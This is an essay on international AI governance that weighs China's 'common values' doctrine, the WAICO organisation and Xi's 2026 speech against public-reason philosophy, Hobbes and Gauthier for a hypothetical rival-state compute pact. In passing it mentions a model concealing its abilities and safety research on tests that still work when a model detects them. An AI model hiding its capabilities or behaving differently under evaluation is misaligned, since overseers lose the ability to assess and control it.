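At the UN General Assembly in September 2015, Xi said that all humanity shares six values: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The party calls these the "common values of humanity". It rejects "universal values", whose advocates also want democracy and freedom. In April 2013 a confidential party directive known as Document No. 9 warned officials that people promoting universal values were trying to weaken the foundations of party rule.

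The main difference between the two terms is who decides what they require. For a believer in universal values, any government that jails peaceful critics violates their freedom. On the party's view, each country realises the common values in its own way. Dunford (2025), an emeritus professor at the University of Sussex, defends this view in *Harmony versus hegemony*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. He argues that Western powers wrongly identify common values with their own institutions. He thinks that democracy can take many forms, and that the test of whether a country is democratic should be whether its political order improves the lives of all its people.

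This resembles Walzer's idea that each people works out similar principles through its own experience. But Walzer's strangers could join a protest march, whereas the Chinese doctrine treats much foreign criticism as interference. Dunford's test of democracy isn't neutral either. It depends on what a government delivers, not on whether citizens can dismiss it, so a benevolent king could pass. Many democrats would reject that test, just as the party would reject one that required competitive elections. Rival governments can agree on the six words only while nobody defines "democracy" and "freedom" precisely.

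### How the doctrine entered AI policy

On 18 October 2023, Xi announced China's first general proposal for governing AI worldwide, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Initiative presents better AI governance as a contribution to the community with a shared future, and lists the six common values as standards for AI development. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Much of the rest concerns relations between states: countries of every size and social system should have equal rights to develop AI, nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs, and no "exclusive groups" should hold other countries back.

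The next major document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), contains neither the shared-future phrase nor the common values. An international AI conference in Shanghai released it in July 2025. The first four of its 13 points concern opportunities, innovation, industrial uses and infrastructure, and safety comes tenth. That point proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. A government that dislikes the doctrine could still support all three measures, so China can evidently make practical safety proposals without invoking the doctrine.

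Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity. Eight more states soon joined, bringing the total to 37, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The United States, Japan, India and every EU country stayed out, as Hárs notes in *WAICO emerges* (2026).

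According to SESEC, WAICO's priorities are to help poorer countries acquire AI skills and technology, to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and to support the UN. None of these would stop a dangerous training run. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that WAICO might be able to produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. But those principles would not bind the United States, which is not a member, and most members have limited technical capabilities. WAICO is therefore better suited to spreading the benefits of AI than to restraining a race between the two leading powers.

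Supporters of WAICO can point out that any state may join. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, but Hárs observed that Guterres had not explicitly endorsed it.

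### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi addressed the conference the day after the signing. Neither the Chinese nor the English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), contains the phrase "community with a shared future". Xi ended with the vaguer hope of "a brighter future for humanity". He used "community with a shared future" that same afternoon in his meeting with the Thai prime minister, so he had not abandoned it. Perhaps he wanted to appeal to governments that are wary of Chinese slogans, but neither text explains the omission.

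The first of the speech's four main proposals promotes innovation, open source and the use of AI throughout the economy. In the second, on risk, Xi said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. In the next sentence, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Near the end of the speech, he asked for constant improvement in measures to "forestall loss of control".

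The English version of Xi's statement makes safety sound more important than the Chinese one does. It says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. That word covers both safety and security, so a speaker can move easily from preventing an AI accident to protecting the state.

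The third proposal concerns culture. Xi said that AI "should not erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations", and that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI. These two demands are hard to combine. If the common values have a definite meaning, training every model to follow them would make models more alike and could reduce that diversity. If each country may define the values for itself, the second demand places almost no limit on what a model can output.

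Suppose a student in Kenya asks a chatbot whether a country without competitive elections can be a democracy. A Chinese model and an American model might answer differently, and both developers could claim to respect democracy. Basu (2026) warns in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that a Chinese company's model might censor material about the right to protest in every country where people use it. By Xi's standard, such a model could erode the political culture of a country where protest is a valued tradition. An American model that presented American ideas about free speech as obviously correct could do the same.

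The fourth proposal is for a global framework in which the UN has an important role and developing countries get help to catch up. Xi added that the world must avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, and cooperation centres for six regional and international groupings.

### Sorting the demands

Some of these demands are thin, meaning that a rival could recognise and accept them without adopting China's politics. Others depend on contested views about states, markets or culture.

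| Demand | Could a rival accept it without adopting China's politics? |
|---|---|
| Prevent loss of control over AI | Yes, since no government wants machines that nobody can stop |
| Set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Yes, although governments may disagree about what to report |
| Shape AI's values by the common values | Only while "democracy" and "freedom" remain vague |
| Protect the diversity of civilisations | Partly, since it could protect a language or excuse censorship |
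| Put development at the centre of AI governance | Many governments would, but others would put safety first |
| Respect sovereignty | In general, but not as a bar to criticism of human rights abuses |
| Stop "overstretching" national security | Not if it means lifting American restrictions on chips |

Chinese statements fairly consistently support the thin demands. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" in AI between countries. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. Its memo quotes the part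 of Xi's speech that Americans could most easily accept, his call for human control, but leaves out his objection in the same speech to overstretching national security.

Development is harder to classify. The wish to escape poverty is at least as widespread as the fear of runaway AI, and a government whose people lack doctors may care more about medical software than about advanced models elsewhere. A rule calling for relief from severe poverty might therefore belong to a minimal morality, though a rule about how much danger the world should accept for the sake of growth would not.

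The demands for openness and control can also conflict. Both Xi's speech and the 2023 initiative support open source, which in AI often means publishing a model so that anyone can download and modify it. Both also call for preventing malicious use, and the initiative mentions terrorists in particular. Publishing a weak model may do little harm, but a developer could not recall the copies of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

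Export controls raise a similar difficulty. A state would serve the survival norm by withholding advanced chips from a laboratory that ignores basic precautions, but it would mainly protect its own lead by withholding them from a careful competitor. The word "overstretching" implies that some security restrictions are legitimate. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, also accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns. But neither she nor Xi explains how to tell a justified restriction from an excessive one.

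In the example pact, this uncertainty could weaken the thin rule. Suppose A limits chip sales to B, and B says it will accept the compute limit only if A lifts the restriction. The compute limit protects both populations, but B would be making it depend on winning a trade dispute. In Shanghai, Xi joined the two demands with "in the meantime" and did not make one a condition of the other.

### Whose interests does the framing serve?

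Critics see the Chinese framing as self-interest in moral language. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published by an Australian security think tank in The Strategist, calls Xi's objection to overstretching national security a "rather brazen effort" to target American technology restrictions. It quotes the law professor Henry Gao, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. It also accuses Beijing of hypocrisy for itself treating trade, data and access to rare earths as matters of security.

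A country that is short of chips has an obvious reason to oppose export controls, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Hypocrisy is a more serious charge than self-interest, because China may not accept the same rule when it goes against China's interests. A ban on placing one country's security above another's would apply to rare earths as well as chips, and Xi did not say that China would give up its own restrictions.

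Other critics say that the framing leaves out individuals. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, not to protect individual liberties. Hárs found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO, apart from references to safe use. The 2023 initiative does include some protection for individuals, since it calls for personal privacy and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. But it condemns only "illegal" collection of personal information, which leaves a government free to authorise its own surveillance by law. It also describes equal rights to develop and use AI as belonging to countries.

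Xiao, who teaches at Tsinghua University and was writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, replies that governments understandably regulate AI according to their own political systems and legal traditions. She wants their rules to work together and says that governance should not become a tool for containing a rival. On this view, China's proposals express common concerns without requiring anyone to adopt China's political model. WAICO's membership gives this some support, since Brazil and South Africa are members and both are democracies. But a government may join for the training and technology without sharing the doctrine, and Basu finds that many developing countries also see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards.

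Leaving out individual rights is easier to defend in a safety pact than in a general doctrine. Two rivals may reasonably omit rights from an agreement on runaway AI if including them would prevent any agreement. But the Chinese doctrine presents freedom and democracy as values that all humanity shares, so a person whose government denies them can fairly ask what protection the doctrine offers. A minimal morality can leave out many things, but it is misleading to include freedom and then let each government decide whether its citizens have it.

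### Do American framings pass the same test?

Recent American statements are mostly less acceptable to a rival than Xi's speech. According to Basu, Vice-President JD Vance prioritised winning the AI race at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the American delegation promoted US "dominance", and a White House adviser said that the world should use American AI "from the bottom up", starting with the chips. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan aims to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". No Chinese government could endorse these goals, so they are not a common morality, though they are more candid than a claim to speak for all humanity.

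Earlier American governments said more about rights but, like China, they combined principle with self-interest. Basu observes that the United States shaped the rules of the internet both to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. An American who dismisses the shared-future doctrine because it helps Chinese firms would have to dismiss the open internet for the same reason.

American officials have also described dangers in terms that a rival could accept. Bessent warned about uncontrollable AI agents and biological weapons without implying anything about how either country should be governed, and Xi did the same when he called for preventing loss of control. If A and B built their pact on those two warnings, A would not have to endorse the shared-future doctrine and B would not have to accept American dominance. They would still have to decide whether A's chip restrictions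 were a safety measure or a way to stay ahead, because any limit on compute also affects who may have the chips.

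## Must the parties have the same reasons for agreeing?

Two states that reject each other's doctrines can sign the same pact only if each has a reason it accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether the reason must be the same. Their debate is mostly about laws within one democracy, and it starts from the principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it.

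A consensus justification of a rule rests on reasons that all the parties share or could share. The philosopher Jonathan Quong favours this approach. A convergence justification rests on each party's own reasons, which the others need not share. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier are its best-known defenders. Markets work this way, since two people can both gain from swapping apples for bananas without knowing why the other wants the fruit. Rawls used both approaches. He wanted citizens to justify principles of justice to one another with shared political reasons, and then left each citizen to fit those principles into a wider outlook, which is how an overlapping consensus forms.

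Quong objects that convergence permits insincerity. Suppose A's prime minister, an atheist, needs a religious party's votes to ratify the example pact, and tells the party's members that the pact honours God's creation. He is offering them a reason he thinks is no good. He could avoid the charge, though, by telling them that he doesn't share their faith but that it seems to him to support the pact.

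A and B share one reason for agreeing, which is that an uncontrolled AI system could kill people in both states. That reason may not be enough for both. In the earlier example of a race, the leader who cared only about his regime preferred the pact if the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, while the leader who cared about the population preferred it above about 2 per cent. If both put the chance at 5 per cent, the shared reason is enough only for the second leader, so the first will sign only if he has another reason of his own.

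### Maritain and the human rights declaration

The best-known precedent for agreeing on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. While the United Nations was preparing it, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked thinkers from many countries what human rights are based on, and later published their replies in *Human Rights* (1949). In the introduction, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain describes a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition no one asks us why".

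Maritain cared why people accepted human rights. In a speech to UNESCO's general conference in 1947, he said that his own justification of those rights was the only one solidly based on truth, and that others were just as sure of theirs. A Christian and a rationalist would go on fighting about those justifications, but they could still write down common principles of action, so long as neither required the other to accept his reasons.

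*Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's formal part in drafting the declaration as brief, though people often tell his story as if it described the drafting. The drafters had a similar argument of their own. In 1948 some delegates wanted the first article to refer to God or to nature. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, pointed out that he had refrained from proposing Confucian ideals and asked the others to show the same restraint. The final article mentions neither God nor nature. The declaration passed with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, including those of the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

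This precedent only partly supports an AI pact. The declaration was not legally binding, so governments gave up little by voting for it. Maritain's Christian and rationalist also differed less than A and B might, because both believed in the rights on moral grounds. He did not discuss a government that supports a rule because the rule keeps it in office. He also doubted that fear could replace shared principles, and warned in the same speech that fear of atomic war was not enough to make people wise.

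### Sunstein on agreeing about particulars

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same pattern in the courts. Judges who disagree about justice still have to decide cases together, and quickly. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that they do so through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without settling the deeper theory. For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because those species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

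People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. As Sunstein notes, they know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The 2026 statements about "human control" are agreements of this sort. By contrast, A and B can both apply the example pact's 24-hour deadline without agreeing on why incidents matter. Sunstein compares such rules to a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, which drivers can accept without a theory of punishment. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular. Negotiators who followed this advice would spend their time defining an incident and keep the preamble short.

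The advice has a limit, because technology will produce cases the negotiators did not foresee, such as the dangerous model trained with a tenth of the compute. To decide such cases, A and B need to agree on at least a modest purpose for the compute limit, such as preventing anyone from building a system that its operators cannot stop. Sunstein would likewise have judges move to more general principles when a case requires it. But his judges belong to one legal system, whose courts can settle the matter, and A and B have no such court.

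### Three standards for a reason

Even defenders of convergence don't accept every reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines three standards from the literature, from least to most demanding. A reason is intelligible if everyone can see that it is justified for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards. It is accessible if everyone can see that it is justified for that person by standards they all share. It is shareable if those shared standards make it a reason for everybody.

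Imagine a village voting on whether to ban fishing in its lake. One resident supports the ban because her ancestors' spirits live in the water. Her neighbours don't believe in spirits, but they can see why someone with her beliefs would support the ban, so her reason is intelligible. A biologist supports the ban because her survey suggests the fish are dying out. Another biologist reads the evidence differently but accepts her methods are sound, so her reason is accessible. If everyone came to accept that the fish were dying out and that the village would go hungry without them, that reason would be shareable.

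Gaus and Vallier require only intelligible reasons. Badano and Bonotti defend the middle standard, accessible reasons, in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. Quong's approach requires shareable reasons. Suppose A's government signs the pact to protect its citizens' rights, B's ruling party signs to stay in power, and the religious party in A votes for it out of a duty to preserve creation.

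| Reason for supporting the pact | Intelligible? | Accessible? | Shareable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It protects citizens' rights | Yes | Only if B accepts individual rights as a standard | No, unless B accepts them |
| It keeps the party in power | Yes | Yes, as a prudential reason | No |
| God commands people to preserve creation | Yes | No, since the standard is a faith that others lack | No |
| An uncontrolled system could kill people in both states | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both accept the evidence |

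The party's reason does surprisingly well on the three standards. A's officials know what it is to want to keep office, so they can follow the party's reasoning more easily than a theologian's. But the standards test only whether other people can understand and check a reason, not whether it is a good reason to impose a rule on anybody. According to the encyclopedia, some intelligible reasons cannot help to justify a law because they concern only benefits to oneself.

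### Does "it keeps us in power" justify the pact?

Whether a party's reason for agreeing justifies the pact depends on who is asking. If A's government asks why B's leaders would keep the pact, "it keeps us in power" is a relevant answer. But that answer does not justify the pact to the people B's leaders govern. Similarly, an employee who swaps his employer's apples for bananas and eats the bananas can explain the swap by saying he was hungry, but that does not justify it to the employer, who owned the apples.

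Suppose the inspectors suspend a training run in B, and an engineer there loses a month's pay and asks why she should accept this. An official could tell her that the pact helps the party stay in office. That explains why her government signed, but it gives her a reason to accept the loss only if she wants the party in office. If he instead tells her that the model may be concealing what it can do and could kill her family, he gives her a reason of her own.

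A pact can be justified to a citizen even if nobody in her government signed it for her sake. The principle of public justification concerns the reasons people have, and someone can have a reason that no official has mentioned. Her government's motive for signing therefore doesn't affect whether the pact is justified to her.

B's officials might reply, as the Chinese white paper on national security does, that the party and the people are inseparable. If the engineer believes this, the party's survival gives her a reason to agree, but it gives none to a neighbour who thinks the party harms him. Convergence requires every member of the public to have a sufficient reason. Theorists allow some idealisation, which means asking what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. A government could abuse this by claiming that any well-informed citizen would support it. If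 citizens cannot safely criticise the party, outsiders have little evidence to check that claim.

The safety reason also may not justify every clause in the pact. Suppose one clause lets B keep incident reports from its own citizens because the party fears embarrassment. Gaus would assess rules separately unless they strongly affect one another. If B would have signed without the clause, the clause needs its own justification, and the party's fear of embarrassment does not give the engineer a reason to accept it. If B would have refused to sign without it, she might reasonably accept the secrecy in exchange for the inspections.

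Requiring that every person have a reason to agree may be too demanding. Schultz-Bergin (2021) explains in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* that critics led by David Enoch argue that for almost any law in a diverse society, somebody will lack a sufficient reason to accept it. Gaus answers that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule. An engineer who thinks a compute limit is too strict may still prefer it to an unrestricted race. This answer fails for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, because he would prefer no limit. Theorists could set his objection aside only by arguing that he is misinformed, but experts themselves disagree about AI.

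### Can parties with different reasons trust each other?

Consensus theorists also object on practical grounds. If A and B share a reason, each can predict roughly when the other will stop complying. If B hides its reason, or has one that A does not understand, A cannot tell which change of circumstances would lead B to leave, and may prepare to leave first.

In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, Kogelmann and Stich (2016) reverse this objection. They consider public officials who want to follow shared principles of justice only if they are confident that others will too. On one reading of Rawls, officials reassure one another by arguing in terms of shared reasons. Kogelmann and Stich reply that such talk can't reassure anyone, because a politician who plans to cheat can speak of the common good as fluently as an honest one.

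A signal shows commitment only if it takes more effort or sacrifice than a cheat would be willing to make. Kogelmann and Stich think convergence discourse meets this condition, because defending a rule from inside other people's outlooks takes a lot of study. They conclude that diversity of outlooks helps, since there is more to learn. On this view, A's foreign minister would reassure B more by showing in detail how the pact fits B's political doctrine than by talking about humanity.

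This is a good reply to the claim that only shared reasons can reassure, but it is less convincing between states than among citizens. *Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018) raises the objection that constituents influence their representatives, so observers cannot know how much a politician risked by speaking. B might think A's foreign minister brave for using the language of B's party when A's voters had demanded a deal. Governments also employ specialists who study rivals to outmanoeuvre them, and a language model can now draft a fluent speech in almost any political vocabulary. *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, a formal comparison of the two kinds of discourse, supports a cautious version of Kogelmann and Stich's conclusion. When enough noncompliant people enter a political system, appeals to shared reasons completely fail to restore order, while convergence discourse does better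 but has serious limits.

Disclosing a reason for agreeing can be useful even when the reason is selfish. If B admits that it fears inspectors will discover how it monitors its citizens, A can agree to limit them to training records, which removes one of B's motives for leaving the agreement. If B speaks only of humanity's future, A learns nothing it can act on. General language may also hide what Sudarshan (2023) calls a verbal agreement, in which the parties accept the same words but mean different things by them.

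Whether separate reasons make a pact more durable depends on how they are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that any given reason has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing within ten years. If A and B both rely on the same reason, the pact has a 10 per cent chance of failing in that time. If each relies on a different reason, and the two lapse independently, the chance rises to 19 per cent, because the pact ends when either state leaves. But if each state has two independent reasons, either of which would be enough, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. A pact therefore gains little if A and B merely have different reasons. It gains much more if rights advocates and believers in A, and generals and scientists in B, would each insist on keeping it for their own reasons.

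### What the scientists agreed in Singapore

Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to discuss the subject, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of that meeting in July. Its contributors include people from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want more research on tests that still work when a model can detect them, on clear red lines for systems that could undermine human control, and on hardware that would let states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets.

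This comes close to a consensus justification. The contributors looked for research that benefits everyone with little or no competitive disadvantage, and compared it with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. They also share methods for judging evidence.

The document is still not an agreement among governments. Some contributors work for public bodies in Singapore, Britain, India, South Korea and Japan, but their contributions do not commit those states to anything. The document describes itself as a scientific consensus and leaves out policy research. Agreeing that researchers should define a red line is also much easier than agreeing to stop at it, and because the contributors looked for cooperation that required little of either side, they avoided the sacrifices that divide Washington and Beijing. Even their definition of control, which is monitoring a system and intervening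 so that it behaves "as desired", doesn't specify whose desires count.

Even so, such work could change which reasons A and B can offer each other. Suppose scientists from both states have accepted a test for whether a model is concealing its abilities. If A then says a model in B is dangerous, B can check the claim by a standard it also accepts. A's alarm becomes an accessible reason, whereas B might previously have dismissed it as a rival's excuse. B's government would still have to decide whether that reason justified a 30-day halt.

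## Does an agreement made from self-interest bind?

A state's reasons for signing a pact can lapse while the pact is still in force. Suppose B signed the example pact because it was behind and wanted to slow A down. Three years later B is ahead, its engineers have found a way to hide a training run from the inspectors, and its leaders no longer see any advantage in the limit. They can admit they promised and still ask why the promise should matter to them now. Hobbes attributed this question to a character he called the Foole.

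### The Foole and Hobbes's reply

Hobbes's Foole accepts that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that others may call this injustice. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after his own preservation and contentment. He is thinking especially of a breach so profitable that whoever commits it can then ignore other people's power as well as their reproaches. Hobbes's examples are about seizing a throne, and a decisive lead in AI, if any state could gain one, would be a modern equivalent.

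Hobbes thinks there is no valid covenant to break if neither party has performed yet and neither has any assurance that the other will. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other party has already performed, or when some power can compel performance. If A has halted a training run in return for B's promise to halt one next year, B faces the Foole's question.

Hobbes's reply has two steps. First, a lucky result doesn't make a foolish act reasonable. A man who stakes his house on a lottery ticket is foolish even if he wins, and so is someone who breaks a covenant when he could expect ruin, even if some accident saves him. Second, a covenant-breaker should expect ruin. Where there is no common power, nobody can survive without allies, and a person who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in an alliance only through their mistake, which he can't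 count on. Hobbes also says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

Concern for their reputation gives states some reason to keep such agreements. Finke expects that if the parties to an AI limit could not physically stop one another from breaking it, the damage to a violator's reputation would be the main reason to comply. He adds that reputation would be especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states that lacked it, though it is uncertain whether they would.

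But Hobbes's reply is weak against a secret breach. He assumes that a man who breaks his covenant shows others what he thinks of covenants, which isn't true of a state that cheats undetected. Hobbes could answer that nobody can rely on keeping such a breach secret. That is plausible for a data centre with thousands of employees, but it only shows that cheating risks discovery, and a large enough gain can justify a small risk.

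Hobbes's argument is weaker still against a breach that leaves no rival able to retaliate. A state that no longer needs allies loses little when they shut it out. Hobbes's only answer is that nobody can reasonably expect such complete success. The doubts already mentioned about whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others support him, but his answer gives a government that doesn't share those doubts no reason to reconsider. The most he could add is that an unreviewed model might kill B's own people. That gives B only a reason to be careful, and B may think it already is.

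### Covenants without an enforcer

Hobbes argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that when two parties with no government over them both promise to act later, their covenant becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some coercive power. States have no such power above them, so the example pact seems to lapse as soon as A suspects B.

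Hobbes limits when suspicion can release a party from a covenant. The suspicion must come from something that happened after the parties made the covenant, because what didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't stop him from performing. If state A knew when it signed that state B was a one-party state with a secretive army, it can't cite either fact later. It could cite B's later refusal to let inspectors into a data centre. Hobbes makes a similar argument against people who thought they could break faith with heretics. If a person's fault is enough to release you from your covenant with him, it should have been enough to stop you making it. By this reasoning, an American or Chinese leader who signed a pact could not later break it on the grounds that the other government had always been untrustworthy.

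Rivals can also reduce the danger of going first by dividing the exchange into small steps. If A halts one run for a week and B then does the same, neither risks much at any point, and each step turns a mutual promise that neither side has carried out into one that one side already has.

The modern law of treaties has a comparable rule. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Finke quotes, lets a state cite an unforeseen and fundamental change as a reason to leave only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would meet this test for an AI limit, but thinks one would probably be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking those inside it. B's discovery that it could now win a race against A would hardly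 qualify, since rivals who make a pact must foresee that one of them may pull ahead.

### Promises made from fear

Hobbes held that a promise made out of fear still binds, even when the fear comes from a threat. On his view, fear of catastrophe would not make the pact less binding. He thought that a prisoner who promises a ransom for his life owes it once his captors have let him go, and that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. He thought that even a promise of money to a thief binds until the civil law cancels it.

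These examples are hard to reconcile with Hobbes's thirteenth chapter, where he writes that without a common power there is no law, and without law no injustice. The ransom is easier to reconcile than the peace treaty, because the captor has already kept his side of the agreement by releasing the prisoner, so the prisoner no longer has reason to suspect that he will break it.

Hobbes thought a weaker prince was bound by a peace he made out of fear of a stronger one, but international law no longer agrees. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. If one state got another's signature by threatening to bomb its data centres, the threatened state would owe nothing under the pact. Two governments that sign because they both fear an uncontrolled AI system are in a different position,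 because neither is coercing the other. They are like someone who insures her house because she fears fire. The insurer did not coerce her, since it neither lit the fire nor threatened to. Trade pressure, such as a threat to cut off chips, lies somewhere in between. Article 52 mentions only force, so such a threat would not by itself make the pact void, though it might make it unfair.

### Gauthier's answer to the Foole

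The philosopher David Gauthier thought the Foole deserved a better answer than Hobbes gave. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Hobbes's answer as political, because it relied on a sovereign to punish people who break their covenants, and Gauthier's as moral, because he thought rational people could learn to restrain themselves.

*Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier's main statement of his view, distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what will benefit her most, given what the others are doing. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair joint plan, provided she expects enough of the others to do the same, even when she could gain by departing from it. She avoids being exploited by racing against any state that she expects to race.

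Gauthier first compared these dispositions among people who can read one another perfectly. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes the comparison as a competition between two arguments. One treats other people's conduct as fixed, so if they are going to cooperate, I gain by cheating. Gauthier rejects it in favor of the other, in which their conduct depends on the disposition they see in me. If I am disposed to cheat, they will refuse to cooperate, and I will never get the chance to cheat them.

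Real people can't read one another perfectly, so Gauthier then assumed they are "translucent", meaning that others can discover their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork" (quoted in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, 2021). Four outcomes are then possible, and Gauthier assigns each a value from 0 to 1.

| Outcome for A | Value to A | In the example pact |
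|---|---|---|
| Defection | 1 | A trains in secret while B keeps to the limit |
| Cooperation | u″ | Both keep to the limit |
| Non-cooperation | u′ | Both race |
| Exploitation | 0 | A keeps to the limit while B trains in secret |

Three probabilities decide which disposition pays:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate;
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises her and exploits her;
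- r is the probability that the other party is a constrained maximiser, which in Gauthier's model is their share of the population.

Whenever two parties neither cooperate nor exploit each other, each gets u′. A constrained maximiser improves on this by u″ − u′ when she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected value is therefore

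u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser improves on u′ only by exploiting a constrained one, which gains her 1 − u′ and has probability rq. Her expected value is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first is greater than the second when rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing everything by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Gauthier derives this condition in chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement*. The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the loss from sometimes meeting a cheat, and it shrinks as cheats become rarer.

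If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the condition becomes p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. If the other party is as likely to be a cheat as not, r is 1/2 and p must be more than three times q. If r is 0.9, p must be more than about 2.1 times q.

The values matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose A thinks a race would be tolerable but a secret breach by its partner would be a disaster, and sets u′ at 0.6 and u″ at 0.7. With r at 1/2, p must then be more than ten times q. Now suppose A thinks a race would be nearly as bad as such a breach, because either could end in catastrophe, and sets u′ at 0.1 while keeping u″ at 0.7. Then p need only be more than about 1.7 times q, so A needs much less assurance about its partner.

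Gauthier's model also assumes that the best outcome for each side is to cheat successfully. By the 1990s, according to Uzan-Milofsky, he had decided that this was the wrong starting point and that a theory of cooperation should solve an assurance game. In such a game, each side does best if both cooperate, but may defect for fear that the other will. AI would be an assurance game if a secret training run endangered the cheat so much that even a selfish government preferred mutual restraint. B would then have no temptation to cheat, but would still need confidence that A would cooperate.

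### What inspection does to p and q

Inspection can raise p, because two states that intend to comply can show each other their training records and chip counts. It can also lower q, because a hidden training run becomes harder to complete. Suppose u′ and u″ are again 1/3 and 2/3, and that without inspectors p is 0.6 and q is 0.3. Then p/q is 2, which is too low for A to benefit from constraint, however likely B is to be a constrained maximiser. If inspectors raise p to 0.8 and cut q to 0.1, p/q is 8, and A does better by being a constrained maximiser if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that B is one too.

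Badly designed inspection can do harm. If the inspectors raise so many false alarms that honest states often give up on each other, p might fall to 0.3. With q still at 0.1, the ratio of p to q would be only 3, and constraint would no longer be the better policy at even odds. Gauthier also uses a single q for both the risk that others exploit A and A's chance of exploiting them, but these could differ between unlike states. If journalists and whistle-blowers make A easier to inspect than B, A has little hope of cheating successfully and more reason to worry that B will.

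Inspectors can find out what a state is doing, but Gauthier's argument depends on what it is disposed to do. By counting B's chips, they cannot tell whether B would break the pact after gaining a lead. If inspection were so thorough that no breach could succeed, even a straightforward maximiser would comply, and A would not need to know which kind of partner it had. In practice, inspection would provide much of the enforcement that Hobbes assigned to the sovereign. The disposition Gauthier describes would matter for the breaches that inspectors were likely to miss.

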